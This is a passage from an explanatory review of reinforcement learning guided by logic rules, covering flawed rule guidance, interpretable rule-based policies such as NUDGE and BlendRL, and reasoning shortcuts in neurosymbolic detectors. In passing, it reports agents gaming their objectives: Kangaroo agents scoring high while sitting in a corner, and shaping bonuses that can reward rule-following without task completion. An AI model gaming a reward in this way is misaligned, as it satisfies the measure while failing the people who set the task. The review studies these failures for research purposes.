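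| Over-planned Household | Any key accepted, plus ten useless steps | As in Household | Slightly slower than in Household | 0% throughout | Best of the four |
| Minecraft | Carrying limit unknown | 0% | 0% | One run in ten, unreliably | All ten runs, close to 100% after 150,000 steps |

How well the exponential potential works depends on its base. In Household, agents trained with a base of 1.01 or less never solved the task, while all the larger bases that Müller and colleagues tried led to success rates between 80 and 100 per cent.

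### Rules that were right in an easier task

In the two studies from Verona, nobody planted an error. Veronese and colleagues and Murari and colleagues took rules from an easy task and reused them in a harder one, where the rules may no longer fit. OfficeWorld has the clearest case. In the easy task the agent delivers coffee to an office, and its rules are:

`goto(X) ← coffee(X), not hasCoffee, not hittingDecoration`

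`goto(X) ← office(X), hasCoffee, not hittingDecoration`

In the harder task, the agent must bring both coffee and mail to the office. This adds a condition, hasMail, that the unchanged second rule doesn't contain. Once the agent picks up the coffee, hasCoffee is true and the rule recommends the office from every location, even if the agent is already there without the mail. The agent has to go against the rule to fetch the mail. It could fetch the mail first, but then it would usually have to ignore the first rule, which recommends going to the coffee. The second rule is right again only when the agent has both items.

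Something similar happens in the patrol task. In the easy version, the agent must visit room A and then room B, and one of the rules Veronese and colleagues print for it is `goto(B) ← visited(A)`. They reuse this rule in a task that continues to room C, where, taken literally, it sends an agent that has visited both A and B back to B.

Averaged over five runs, SR-DQN, the paper's method, still ended with a higher return in both harder tasks than either plain DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) or DQN with a reward machine. One plausible reason is that the coffee rules are right for the first part of the trip, which an unguided agent has to discover for itself. Another is that in OfficeWorld the exploration rate, which also controls how much the rules influence the agent, falls to 0.05 within the first tenth of training.

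Murari and colleagues gave the coffee rules to their two PPO methods. H-PPO-Product, which raises the probabilities of recommended actions, learned fastest but levelled off at a return slightly above 0.65. H-PPO-SymLoss, which puts the rules into the loss, started slowly and finished highest. The H-PPO-Product method itself, rather than the coffee rule, may have caused the plateau, because it also levelled off early in the three-room patrol, where Murari and colleagues used a complete set of rules.

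The DoorKey results are more impressive, but they provide less evidence about flawed rules. The rules came from a five-by-five grid with one key, where the condition on colour hardly matters. On an eight-by-eight grid with one key, SR-DQN and its baselines did about equally well. With two or four keys, SR-DQN earned more than twice the return of DQN. On a 16-by-16 grid with four keys, Veronese and colleagues found that every method they tried did badly, but H-PPO-Product later came close to the optimum there. In all these grids, the advice to take the key matching the door is correct, and it becomes more useful as the number of wrong keys grows. Neither team reports reversing or removing the colour condition, which would have been an easy way to test their claim that the methods tolerate imperfect rules.

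### Stronger, weaker and fading guidance

Veronese and colleagues varied the strength of the guidance on the eight-by-eight grid with four keys. The guidance worked badly when their confidence setting ρ was 0.5 or lower, and also when it was close to 1. They attribute the poor results near 1 to the limited accuracy of rules learned in a simpler task. But the key rule is correct in this grid, so something else may be the cause. If the rule is to pick up the right key whenever it is in view, an agent with ρ near 1 will spend most of its exploratory steps trying to pick up a key it cannot reach.

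They also changed how fast and how far the exploration rate ε falls. Lower settings reduced the return considerably, and a high final value made the policy unstable. They read the first result as evidence that the rules need enough influence. However, an agent with a lower ε both gets less advice and tries fewer random actions, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A third comparison tested each half of the method alone. Rescaling the Q-values worked almost as well as the full method, while biased exploration helped less but gave the fastest start. Most of the benefit therefore came from rescaling, which can keep an agent repeating a useless action, as the DoorKey calculation showed.

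Murari and colleagues also tested whether it helped to fade the rules out completely, as in their main experiments. For H-PPO-SymLoss, a falling weight on the rules did best in all three environments. A high constant weight often suppressed early exploration, and a low one gave too little help later.

With H-PPO-Product, however, results in the hardest tasks, including the largest DoorKey grids and the three-room patrol, tended to improve when 20 or 40 per cent of the rules' influence was left in place permanently. The paper reports slightly worse results only for the simple coffee delivery, for which the rules are correct. It does not list coffee and mail, the task with the wrong rule, among the improvements. The differences were mostly small and had no obvious relation to the quality of the rules.

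Guided agents did worse than plain PPO in two cases. One was WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball around a box and has to touch other moving balls in a set order of colours. The rules cover only red and then green, which is still part of the harder tasks, but those tasks add a blue-cyan sequence and then a magenta-yellow one. H-PPO-Product had the highest return with two sequences, close to 0.6, and was the only method to make progress with three. H-PPO-SymLoss did worse than plain PPO with two sequences and was ineffective with three. Murari and colleagues suspect that changing the loss so early leaves the agent too little room to explore. Both methods used the same rules, so the gap between them comes from how each one applies them.

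The other case was DoorKey with four keys on the smaller grid. The rules were correct, but the comparison agent, which received bonuses for obeying them and for progress through a reward machine, earned nothing throughout training and performed worst of all the agents. Such bonuses can reward an agent for obeying a rule forever without finishing the task, which would produce this result, but Murari and colleagues don't report what the agents were doing.

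### A high score in the wrong corner

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a joey at the top of the screen. Punching enemies also earns points. Standard agents learn to punch enemies, then stay in a corner of the bottom floor until time runs out.

Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, used rules to get agents out of that corner. They first trained a small policy, called an option, for each of several skills such as climbing or dodging coconuts, with a separate reward for each skill. Hand-written rules then selected an option to suit the situation, and a gate mixed that option's choice of action with that of a neural network trained at the same time. For DQN and its relative C51, they instead used the rules and options to play the game and trained the network on the recorded games. In a second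 phase, they dropped the rules and trained the network on the ordinary game score.

The table gives average scores and the share of games in which the agent reached each floor.

| Agent | Score | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO combined with rules and options | 5,351 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Rules and options alone | 2,238 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
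| C51 | 13,854 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C51 after pretraining | 8,193 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DQN | 14,822 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DQN after pretraining | 114,665 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PPO scored well above the combined agent, although it never left the ground floor and the combined agent reached the fourth floor half the time. C51 shows the same reversal. An agent that received the positions of all the objects as extra input, but had no rules, scored 14,247 and also stayed in the corner. So did an agent that used a neural network as manager in place of the rules. The rules, rather than the extra information or the division into levels, seem to have made the agents climb.

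After the second phase, the PPO network scored 131,842. It was probably finishing the level repeatedly, since the game restarts at the first level. The paper doesn't give floor-by-floor results for this agent, although they would be useful for this game.

In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player rescues divers and has to surface for air, pretraining lowered scores at first. The pretrained PPO network scored 1,802 against 3,247 for ordinary PPO, and DQN (1,966 against 3,259) and C51 (2,774 against 4,381) showed similar drops. Ye and colleagues suggest that the rules or the options may have been poor. The rules have at least one gap, which appears when oxygen runs low before the submarine has picked anybody up. The rule for getting air requires low oxygen and at least one diver on board, and the rule for collecting a diver requires high oxygen, so neither applies. The remaining rules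 can then only select shooting or waiting, and the training for both of these options penalised moving up or down. The rules for the gate also give control to the logic whenever oxygen is low, which reduces the network's influence just when the rules are no help. Whether this happened often enough to explain the low scores is unknown, because nobody repaired the rules and ran the experiment again.

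The PPO network recovered from the damage after the second phase, reaching 4,759 in Seaquest, above ordinary PPO. This is mildly reassuring, given the paper's warning that ordinary training may struggle to override badly designed rules. The Donkey Kong results suggest that rules and options that perform poorly alone can still improve training. They scored 905 alone and plain PPO scored 4,536, while the two combined reached 33,657, with large variation between games.

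### Advice that is wrong some of the time

In *Navigating Errors* (2025), Edmondson and Petrick varied the amount of error directly. Their agents had to cross a square area from one corner to the opposite corner. The natural route is roughly diagonal, but the shaping rewards favoured a path along two edges, so observers could see whether an agent was following the advice. At each step, the experimenters reversed the sign of the shaping reward with a fixed probability between 0 and 0.5, which made good moves look bad and bad moves look good. (The printed formula swaps the two cases, apparently by mistake.) They trained each algorithm 15 times at each error rate.

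Q-learning and DQN played Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice. With 10 per cent errors, Q-learning took about twice as long to learn, and it became unreliable as the rate approached 40 per cent. DQN became unstable at much lower error rates, but only one agent failed to find a good policy in the end across 60 runs with error rates up to 30 per cent. PPO and another algorithm, SAC, steered a ball through a continuous maze. PPO learned at about the same speed with 30 per cent errors as with none, struggled at 40 per cent and collapsed at 50. SAC was clearly unstable at 30 per cent and unreliable at 40.

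Edmondson and Petrick think DQN and SAC were harmed more because both store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they also learn repeatedly from each wrong reward. Q-learning and PPO discard their experience after using it. Edmondson and Petrick suggest recalculating the advice at each update but did not test this.

These thresholds are higher than one should expect for a wrong rule. If F is the correct shaping reward and the sign flips with probability e, the average reward is

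(1 − e)F − eF = (1 − 2e)F

With 30 per cent errors, the agent still receives 40 per cent of the correct guidance on average, plus a lot of noise that averages out over many visits to the same place. A rule that recommends the key of the wrong colour makes the same mistake on every visit, so averaging doesn't help. The study is therefore more informative about inconsistent advisers, such as the language models Edmondson and Petrick have in mind, than about a faulty rule.

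Edmondson and Petrick found that an agent's behavior in training did not always predict its behavior in tests. The SAC agents followed the edges in both training and the final tests. The PPO agents also followed the edges during training, but used both routes in the tests. When Edmondson and Petrick removed the randomness from the PPO policy, it took only the diagonal, which it had never used in training. They have no explanation for this.

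### Small tasks, few runs and chosen flaws

Nearly all of these tasks are grids or mazes that a person could solve in a minute or two, and the Atari games are not much more like a warehouse or a road. A wrong rule does limited damage when an agent can find the solution by chance, as in the Mario task. In Minecraft the agent couldn't, and the same kind of mistake caused two of the three methods that used the plan to fail in nearly every run. It is unclear which result is the better guide to larger problems.

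The studies also used few runs. Most used ten or fifteen per setting, Veronese and colleagues used five, and Murari and colleagues give no number in their text. All ten Minecraft runs with the exponential potential succeeded, but if the true failure rate were one in four, ten successes in a row would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. Ten successes are enough to compare an algorithm with one that almost always fails, but not to justify relying on an agent.

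The researchers also chose the flaws, often ones they already had a remedy for. Efthymiadis and colleagues planted imaginary flags, the one mistake their procedure can correct, and Müller and colleagues lengthened the Household plan to expose the weakness of the linear potential. Real mistakes in a rule set are more likely to resemble the unintended gap in the Seaquest rules. Only Grześ and Kudenko, Efthymiadis and colleagues, and Edmondson and Petrick trained the same agents on the same task with both correct and flawed guidance. The other experiments can show whether flawed guidance was better than none, but mostly not how much harm the flaw itself did.

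Almost all the results are returns or success rates, which reflect a bad habit only if it lowers the reward. A Household agent that picks up the orange key first and then goes back for the green one still counts as a success. Only the Kangaroo floors and the maze routes showed directly what the agents had learned to do, and in both cases the behaviour differed from what one would expect from the scores or the training.

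## What authors found by reading policies learned as logic rules

Some Kangaroo agents earned high scores while standing in a corner, and nobody could have known this from the scores alone. If a policy consists of rules, people can examine the policy itself. Since 2019, several research groups have trained such agents and published the learned rules with comments. They found some real faults by reading the rules. A few of the published rules also look wrong, but the groups do not discuss them.

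### How an agent learns weighted rules

Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small adjustments. Ordinary logic doesn't allow these, because a rule is either in the policy or not. *Differentiable logic* allows them by giving every condition a truth value between 0 and 1 and every candidate rule an adjustable weight. In *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) used differentiable logic to build an agent called NUDGE. They tested it on games including GetOut, where the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies.

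Suppose the agent has two candidate rules for jumping, here in simplified form:

`A: jump ← enemy(X), closeby(X)`

`B: jump ← key(X), closeby(X)`

Two enemies are in view. The grounding gives enemy(X) a truth value of 0.9 for both, and closeby(X) a value of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. For "and", the agent multiplies, so the body of rule A is true to degree 0.72 for the nearer enemy and 0.27 for the farther one. Either enemy is a reason to jump, so the agent then needs an "or", for which it uses a soft version of the maximum:

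softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ log(exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ))

(Here γ is a smoothing constant, not the discount factor.) At γ = 0.1, the values 0.72 and 0.27 give 0.721. A plain maximum would give almost the same number, but it would discard the farther enemy's value, so training could not learn from it. For rule B, if the object is certainly a key but is far away, the result is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2.

The rules' weights come from a *softmax*, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each number and divides by the total. If the raw weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27. The score for jumping is therefore

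0.73 × 0.721 + 0.27 × 0.2 ≈ 0.58

The full system has several such sets of weights. Each set softly picks one rule from the whole list, and the system combines the results with another soft maximum.

A second softmax turns the action scores into probabilities. If "right" scores 0.3, and "left" and "idle" score 0, the agent jumps with probability 0.35. Even a score of 1 against three zeros would give a probability of only 0.48. Unless the code rescales the scores first, an agent whose rule is certainly true and has all the weight will still choose another action more than half the time.

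If the jump turns out better than expected, training raises the score for jumping in that situation by changing each raw weight in proportion to the rule's share times the difference between the rule's truth value and the current score. For A this is 0.73 × (0.721 − 0.58), or about +0.10, and for B it is about −0.10. If A's raw weight reaches 2 while B's is still 0, A's share is 0.88 and the score for jumping in the same situation is 0.66. If A and B always had the same truth value, both changes would be zero, so training could not separate the rules and their shares would depend on their starting weights.

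### Rules built from templates

Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to bring this kind of rule learning into reinforcement learning. Their system, NLRL, generates its candidates from templates. A template fixes how many variables a rule has and whether its body may use *invented predicates*, which are unnamed helpers that the agent defines during training. The program then writes out every rule that fits. As Beretta, Monica and Bergenti (2023), in *Results on a State-Driven Method for Rule Construction in Neural-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, point out, each body must have exactly two conditions. The DoorKey pickup rule has four, so NLRL would need two helpers to express it:

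`pickup(X) ← pred1(X), pred2(X)`

`pred1(X) ← key(X), notCarrying`

`pred2(X) ← sameColor(X,Y), door(Y)`

If the designers allow only one helper, the agent cannot learn this rule however long it trains. If they allow many, the number of candidates grows very quickly.

Jiang and Luo also had to make the weights easy to interpret. If an agent calculated probabilities by dividing each action's value by the total, values of 0.02 and 0.001 for two actions would already make it choose the first 95 per cent of the time. It would then have no incentive to raise any weight towards 1. They report that this method produced "tricky policies". In their version, an action's value is roughly its probability. If the values add up to less than 1, the agent spreads the remainder evenly over all actions. It divides by the total only if they add up to more than 1.

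In one of their tasks, the agent has to pile four blocks into a single column. It gets a reward of 1 for finishing and loses 0.02 per step. It learned these rules:

`0.964  pred1(X,Y) ← on(X,Z), top(Y)`

`0.970  pred2(X) ← on(X,Y), isFloor(Y)`

`0.923  pred4(X,Y) ← pred2(X), pred1(Y,X)`

`0.960  pred3(X) ← on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X)`

`0.903  move(X,Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)`

Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation for pred1, and the other rules make sense only after the reader substitutes the helper predicates into one another. The resulting policy is clear, and under it the agent moves a block that stands alone on the floor onto a column at least two blocks high.

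Jiang and Luo read the rules and found that they do not favor any action when all the blocks are on the floor, because there is no column yet. The agent then moves at random. Every training episode starts in this state, and the printed weights are enough to estimate how much this lowers the return. At the start, 12 of the 25 possible actions put one block on another, so the agent wastes about 1.1 steps before it has a column. It also loses a little on the last move, whose value is 0.72, the product of the weights along the chain of rules. Together these losses lower the return from the best possible 0.94 to about 0.91, which matches the 0.910 that Jiang and Luo measured.

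Their second example is a five-by-five grid with a cliff along the bottom row, between the start on the left and the goal on the right:

`0.990  right() ← current(X,Y), succ(Z,Y)`

`0.561  down() ← pred(X), last(X)`

`0.411  down() ← current(X,Y), last(X)`

`0.988  pred(X) ← zero(Y), current(X,Z)`

`0.653  left() ← current(X,Y), succ(X,X)`

`0.982  up() ← current(X,Y), zero(Y)`

Here current(X,Y) means the agent is in column X and row Y, and succ(Z,Y) means Y is the number after Z. The agent goes up from the bottom row, right in every other row, and down in the last column. The rule for "left" requires a number to come after itself, so it never applies. The two rules for "down" are equivalent, because pred(X) only means X is the current column. Together they give "down" a value of about 0.97, so someone who looked only at the higher weight would underestimate how strongly the policy favors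 it.

The fault is in the first rule, which still gives "right" a high value when the agent has reached the right-hand wall. Jiang and Luo noticed this and saw that it hurt the agent more from other starting squares. In the last column, "right" has a value of 0.99, slightly higher than "down", so the agent walks into the wall about half the time and needs about two attempts for each step down. If these collisions are the only loss, the returns should be as follows.

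| Test | Best possible return | Predicted from the rules | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left, as in training | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.862 |
| Top left | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.749 |
| Top right | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.809 |
| Centre | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.859 |
| Six-by-six grid | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.841 |
| Seven-by-seven grid | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.824 |

Someone with the rules and weights can therefore find the fault and estimate by hand how much it hurts performance, without running the agent. However, the task is tiny and its predicates are exact. Adding a condition that there is a column further to the right would fix the rule, but Jiang and Luo do not report trying this.

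Beretta and colleagues tried to do without templates. Their program takes the complete list of possible states, splits each state into groups of connected facts and turns the groups into candidate rules. In the block tasks, nearly all the facts are connected, which made the rules too long and numerous for training to finish. On the cliff grid, one run in five got stuck with a policy that reached the goal only occasionally, and all runs failed when wind sometimes pushed the agent downwards.

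Their method also always gives one rule for each action a weight of 1 and another a weight of 0, which they say can rule out the best policy. The action "left" is probably an example. NLRL avoided moving left by putting weight on a rule that could never apply. But rules built from real states all apply somewhere, so their method would give full weight to a rule for "left" that applies in at least one square.

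In *Differentiable Logic Machines*, Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) put weights on predicates instead of whole rules and describe the result as fully interpretable. Beretta and colleagues object that this method learns only rules about particular objects, with no variables.

### Rules proposed by a neural agent

NUDGE uses a neural agent that has already learned the game to find candidate rules. The search starts with a very general rule, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and adds one condition at a time. It scores each new rule by how well an agent with only that rule would agree with the neural agent. It divides this score by how often the rule's conditions hold, so that a rule doesn't score well just because it nearly always applies. It then keeps the best few rules and extends them again.

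The neural agent's flaws therefore limit the search for rules. If it never took some action, all rules for that action get the same score and the search is random, as Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge. A Kangaroo agent that had settled in its corner would give little help in finding rules about ladders. People also choose the predicates in advance, and the agent cannot learn a rule that needs a predicate they left out. In the two Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues tested, experts supplied the candidate rules.

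The learned rules use only named predicates, which makes them easier to read than NLRL's. For GetOut, the rule with the highest weight is:

`0.574  jump(X) ← closeby(O1,O2), type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy)`

The other four are all sensible. They send the agent left or right, towards the key if it has no key and towards the door if it has one.

The rules for another game, 3Fishes, are not. There the agent is a fish that should eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one. Three of the published rules, with the object types filled in, are:

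`0.779  right_to_eat ← is_bigger_than(agent,fish), on_left(fish,agent)`

`0.445  down_to_dodge ← is_bigger_than(fish,agent), on_left(fish,agent)`

`0.601  up_to_eat ← is_bigger_than(fish,agent), on_left(fish,agent)`

The rules named "down to dodge" and "up to eat" have identical conditions, so when a bigger fish is on the left, one supports going down and the other supports going up. The name "up to eat" is also wrong, since the agent cannot eat a bigger fish. Delfosse and colleagues added these names themselves for clarity, so the names were not learned in training. If on_left has the same meaning as in GetOut, the rule with the highest weight sends the agent to the right when its prey is on the left.

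Delfosse and colleagues present this list as an interpretable policy and do not mention its problems. They also report that NUDGE did better than a neural agent in 3Fishes. Either the printed rules differ from the ones the agent used, or the agent did well despite them. Either way, the problems were published even though anyone could read the rules.

Colour doesn't appear in the eight rules for Loot, a game in which each key opens the chest of the same colour. The omission may be harmless. The condition have_key takes the chest as its argument, so the code behind it could be checking for the right key, but the rules don't show whether it does.

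Another experiment shows how much an agent's performance depends on the rule weights. Delfosse and colleagues ran agents with NUDGE's rules but set every weight to 1. In Loot, these agents scored 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57), while NUDGE scored 5.66. The rule set may have included candidates that training had nearly eliminated. Even so, someone who reads the rules without their weights could be reading a policy that plays no better than chance.

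### Changing a rule without retraining

NUDGE also provides the best-known example of editing a learned policy. In a variant of 3Fishes, all the fish are the same size, and the agent should eat green fish and dodge red ones. Delfosse and colleagues replaced the size condition with a colour condition, without retraining the agent. The edited agent scored 3.26, compared with −0.37 for the neural agent and −0.64 for random play.

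Being able to edit the rules is an advantage, because nobody knows which of a network's numbers to change to make it respond to colour instead of size. The comparison is uneven, however, because a person adapted the logic agent's rules to the new game and the neural agent got no such help. The edit must also have involved more than replacing "bigger than" with "same colour as" everywhere, because "bigger than" depends on the order of the two fish, unlike "same colour as". That replacement would have turned the rule for dodging a bigger fish into a rule for dodging a fish of the agent's own colour, which is the one it should eat. The editors presumably wrote "not the same colour" in the dodging rules.

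The experiment shows that people can adapt a working policy to a new game, but it does not show a repair, in which someone reads a learned policy, finds a fault, edits the rule and measures the improvement. Jiang and Luo stopped after finding a fault, although the right-hand wall would have been an easy case to repair.

### Rules written by a language model

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to write the rules. GPT-4o received descriptions of the game and the desired behaviour, with some of NUDGE's rules as examples. It also wrote the predicates and the code that grounds them. Training adjusted only the weights of these rules, so the logic part could not learn a rule that GPT-4o had not written.

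Shindo and colleagues tested this limit on purpose by leaving out of their instructions that the player can shoot in Seaquest, punch in Kangaroo or jump over barrels in Donkey Kong. A neural network, trained at the same time, had to make up for the missing rules. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, an overview of the group's work, describes a logic policy that has no rule for shooting and a neural policy that takes over when the player is under threat.

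The agent mixes the two policies as

π = β × (neural policy) + (1 − β) × (logic policy)

and a further set of weighted rules determines β. The combination works well. It scored 4,204 in Seaquest, close to the human score of 4,425, while an agent with the same logic rules and no network scored 64, which is below random play. Most of the skill in this game is therefore in the network or in the way the two parts work together.

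The published rules for Seaquest include these:

`0.98  neural_agent(X) ← close_by_enemy(P,E)`

`0.02  logic_agent(X) ← oxygen_low(B)`

`0.21  up_air(X) ← oxygen_low(B)`

`0.22  down_to_diver(X) ← higher_than_diver(P,D), visible_diver(D)`

BlendRL's rule for surfacing when oxygen is low is less reassuring than it looks, because training left very little weight on the rule that gives control to the logic in that situation. If a shark is nearby when oxygen is low, the network has most of the influence over what the agent does. According to Shindo and colleagues, purely neural agents in this game keep shooting sharks and never refill their oxygen. The network inside BlendRL may have learned to do better, but a reader can't tell that from the rules.

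When the logic has control, its rules only slightly favor one action over another. The weights of all six action rules lie between 0.21 and 0.24. With the softmax from the jumping example, an action with a fully true rule is only about 1.25 times as likely as an action with no rule. If oxygen is low while a diver is visible below, the rules support going up and going down almost equally.

Some plain mistakes also got through. All three worked examples in the instructions for inventing predicates swap left and right, so a player with a key on the left should go right to get it. The language model still wrote the rules for divers and ladders correctly. The printed code for closeness returns a higher value the farther away an object is, and a reader could not detect this error from a rule containing the words "close by".

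The group has continued to use language models to write rules. In *Learning from Less*, Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025) used the same differentiable logic on DoorKey to provide extra rewards and to plan. GPT-4o drafted the rules, and people checked and refined them before use.

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) describes NEXUS, a system in which rules choose among a few skills rather than individual actions, and a neural network carries out each skill. The Seaquest policy is to surface if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board; otherwise fight if an enemy is close; otherwise rescue a diver if there is one; otherwise fight. GPT-4o wrote the first draft of the rules, and the researchers then set thresholds and changed the order of priority. The researchers did read and correct the rules, but they did so before training and report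 no scores for the uncorrected draft.

### How much of the policy a reader can see

Learning a policy as logic rules has clear advantages. The rules are the policy itself, so they describe it exactly, whereas extracting rules from a trained network can lose information. A person can also trace a fault to a particular rule and change it, as with the collisions with the wall, which came from one line. Rules with variables also carry over to larger problems. Jiang and Luo trained an agent to unstack four blocks and tested it on seven, where it scored 0.868 out of a possible 0.88. A neural network with the same training scored −0.98, which means it never finished.

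Delfosse and colleagues add that differentiable rules can explain single decisions. In one GetOut scene, they calculated how strongly each condition affected the agent's choice to go right. The conditions that mattered most were that the agent had no key and that the key was to its right. For a neural agent in the same scene, the key's position and speed scored highest, although the key does not move. The agent's position was not among the top four inputs.

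This case holds in full only if the agent's decisions involve no neural network and the reader takes the weights into account. BlendRL doesn't meet the first condition, because a network makes some of its decisions. As more enemies appear during a game of Seaquest, the network makes more of the decisions, so the rules cover less of the agent's behaviour. Shindo and colleagues found that when the network was choosing the actions, the explanation from the rules could leave out a monkey standing next to the player in another game. They also had a language model turn these explanations into fluent paragraphs about why the agent acted. The language model received only the facts from the logic part and the action taken, so it would produce an equally confident paragraph even if the network had chosen the action for some other reason.

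Emunds and colleagues make a similar criticism of BlendRL, but the rules in NEXUS don't fully show how its agent decides either. In one version, the rules only list the allowed skills, and a network picks one. When the rules allowed surfacing, the agent chose it 70 per cent of the time, and nothing in the rules explains the other 30 per cent.

A long policy is hard to read even when it contains no neural network. Emunds and colleagues counted 16 rules and 46 conditions in a NUDGE policy for Seaquest, and calculated that a reader has to check 23.56 conditions on average to follow one decision. The NEXUS policy has 4 rules and 4 conditions and requires 3 checks on average, not counting its neural skills. The 23.56 figure is probably too low, because it assumes that the reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies, whereas NUDGE evaluates every rule and blends the results.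 To work out what the agent will do, a reader needs all 46 conditions and all the weights, but the published list leaves out the weights.

Some of the 16 rules also conflict. The rules up_evade and down_evade both apply when a visible enemy is close by and at the same depth, but the action is to go up in one and down in the other. Either action is good, since the submarine can escape in both directions, but together the rules can leave it wavering in front of a shark. If the submarine is facing the shark, a rule for firing applies too. Another pair of rules has the same conflict for missiles. The NUDGE agent in this study scored 47 points on average, against 915 for an ordinary PPO agent. Nobody has established whether the conflicts caused the low score, but a reader who approved the rules one by one would not have expected it.

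In all these studies, the people who read the rules had also built the agents. The closest to an independent reading is the re-examination of NUDGE and BlendRL by Emunds and colleagues, but two of the four researchers, Delfosse and Kersting, had worked on both systems. Emunds and colleagues printed the 16 rules to show how long such a policy can get and did not comment on the conflicting pairs. They measured readability by counting conditions and left a study with human readers for later.

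## Whether predicates mean what their names say

The people who read these policies could mostly assume that the predicates meant what their names said, because a programmer or a language model had written the code that evaluates them (though BlendRL's code for closeness was backwards). A robot with a camera instead relies on a trained network, called a *detector*, which often learns only from whether the robot's final decisions were right. The text of the rules stays the same whatever the detector has learned.

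### Two detectors that are wrong together

Suppose a robot stands in an airlock with two doors. If exactly one door is open, the robot should move, and a separate steering system takes it out through that door. It should wait if both are open, because something has failed, or if both are closed, because there is no way out. The robot learns a detector for open(inner) and another for open(outer), and its only feedback is whether moving or waiting was correct. Here is what happens with correct detectors and with detectors that always report the opposite of the truth.

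| Inner door | Outer door | Correct detectors report | Decision | Inverted detectors report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | false, false | wait | true, true | wait |
| closed | open | false, true | move | true, false | move |
| open | closed | true, false | move | false, true | move |
| open | open | true, true | wait | false, false | wait |

The decisions agree in every row. Since the table covers every possible situation, more training of this kind cannot reveal which pair of detectors the robot has. Then somebody adds a rule for choosing a door:

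`exit(X) ← door(X), open(X)`

If only the outer door is open, the inverted detectors make open(inner) true, and the robot drives into the closed inner door. A rule meant to sound an alarm when both doors are open would stay silent when both are open and go off when both are shut. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) points out that, in such systems generally, the error surfaces only later, when another task reuses the predicates.

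This is a *reasoning shortcut*: the system gives the right answers and satisfies its rules, but its predicates track something other than what their names say. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, made the idea precise enough to count shortcuts. Write g for the true facts of a situation, α(g) for the facts the detectors report, and β for the step from facts to a decision by the rules. A grounding α fits the training data perfectly if

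β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The correct grounding, α(g) = g, always fits. Any other grounding that fits is a shortcut. In the airlock, separate detectors for the two doors allow one shortcut, the double inversion. If a single network takes both doors as input and outputs both predicates, it can give either the correct description or its opposite in each of the four situations, independently of the other three. It can swap "both open" with "both closed" and "only inner" with "only outer", so 2⁴ = 16 groundings fit, and 15 of them are wrong.

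### Four conditions

The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the situations in the training data, the training objective and the kinds of detector the network can represent.

The rules matter because some of them discard information. The later overview by Marconato and colleagues compares two rules for a pair of predicates that are each 0 or 1. If the answer is 2C₁ + C₂, each combination gives a different answer, so a system with the right answers must have the right predicates. If the answer is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations give the same answer, so the detectors can confuse them and the answer will still be right. Most rules for choosing actions are like the second, since an agent usually has far fewer actions than situations.

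Gaps in the data create further shortcuts. In another example from the overview, a system learns to add two handwritten digits from pictures. If it trains only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 can only be right if the 5 is read as a 5. That determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

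A training objective that scores only the answers does not favour the right grounding, and it can even reward a detector that reports nothing. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes how a system can satisfy "if P then Q" by always reporting that P is false. For example, a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake". Methods that put rules into the loss run this risk unless something else in the training penalises missed detections.

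The design of the detector can remove shortcuts, but not reliably. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three methods on a task like the airlock with three predicates, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of them is true. The training data covered every combination. All the runs that had learned the task almost perfectly, 30 for each method, had learned a shortcut. When the researchers made the network process each predicate separately, none did. If they used one shared detector for all three, this is because inverting all three predicates turns an odd count into an even one, which makes the answers wrong. The same design would not have helped with two predicates, because inverting both leaves the answer unchanged.

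### High scores with wrong predicates

The 2023 experiments measured answers and predicates separately, using the F1 score. F1 combines the share of a detector's reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and its maximum is 100. In one task, the system again adds two digits, but it trains on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. Because 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 both equal 12, the system can mistake a 4 for a 3 and an 8 for a 9 and still get the sum right.

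Without any remedy, the three methods scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and between 0.1 and 0.3 on the digits. Random guessing would get about one digit in ten right, so the detectors had learned to tell the digits apart but consistently gave them the wrong names.

The table gives the digit scores with various remedies. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the detectors' probabilities. Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks do something similar with fuzzy logic.

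| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Labelled digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
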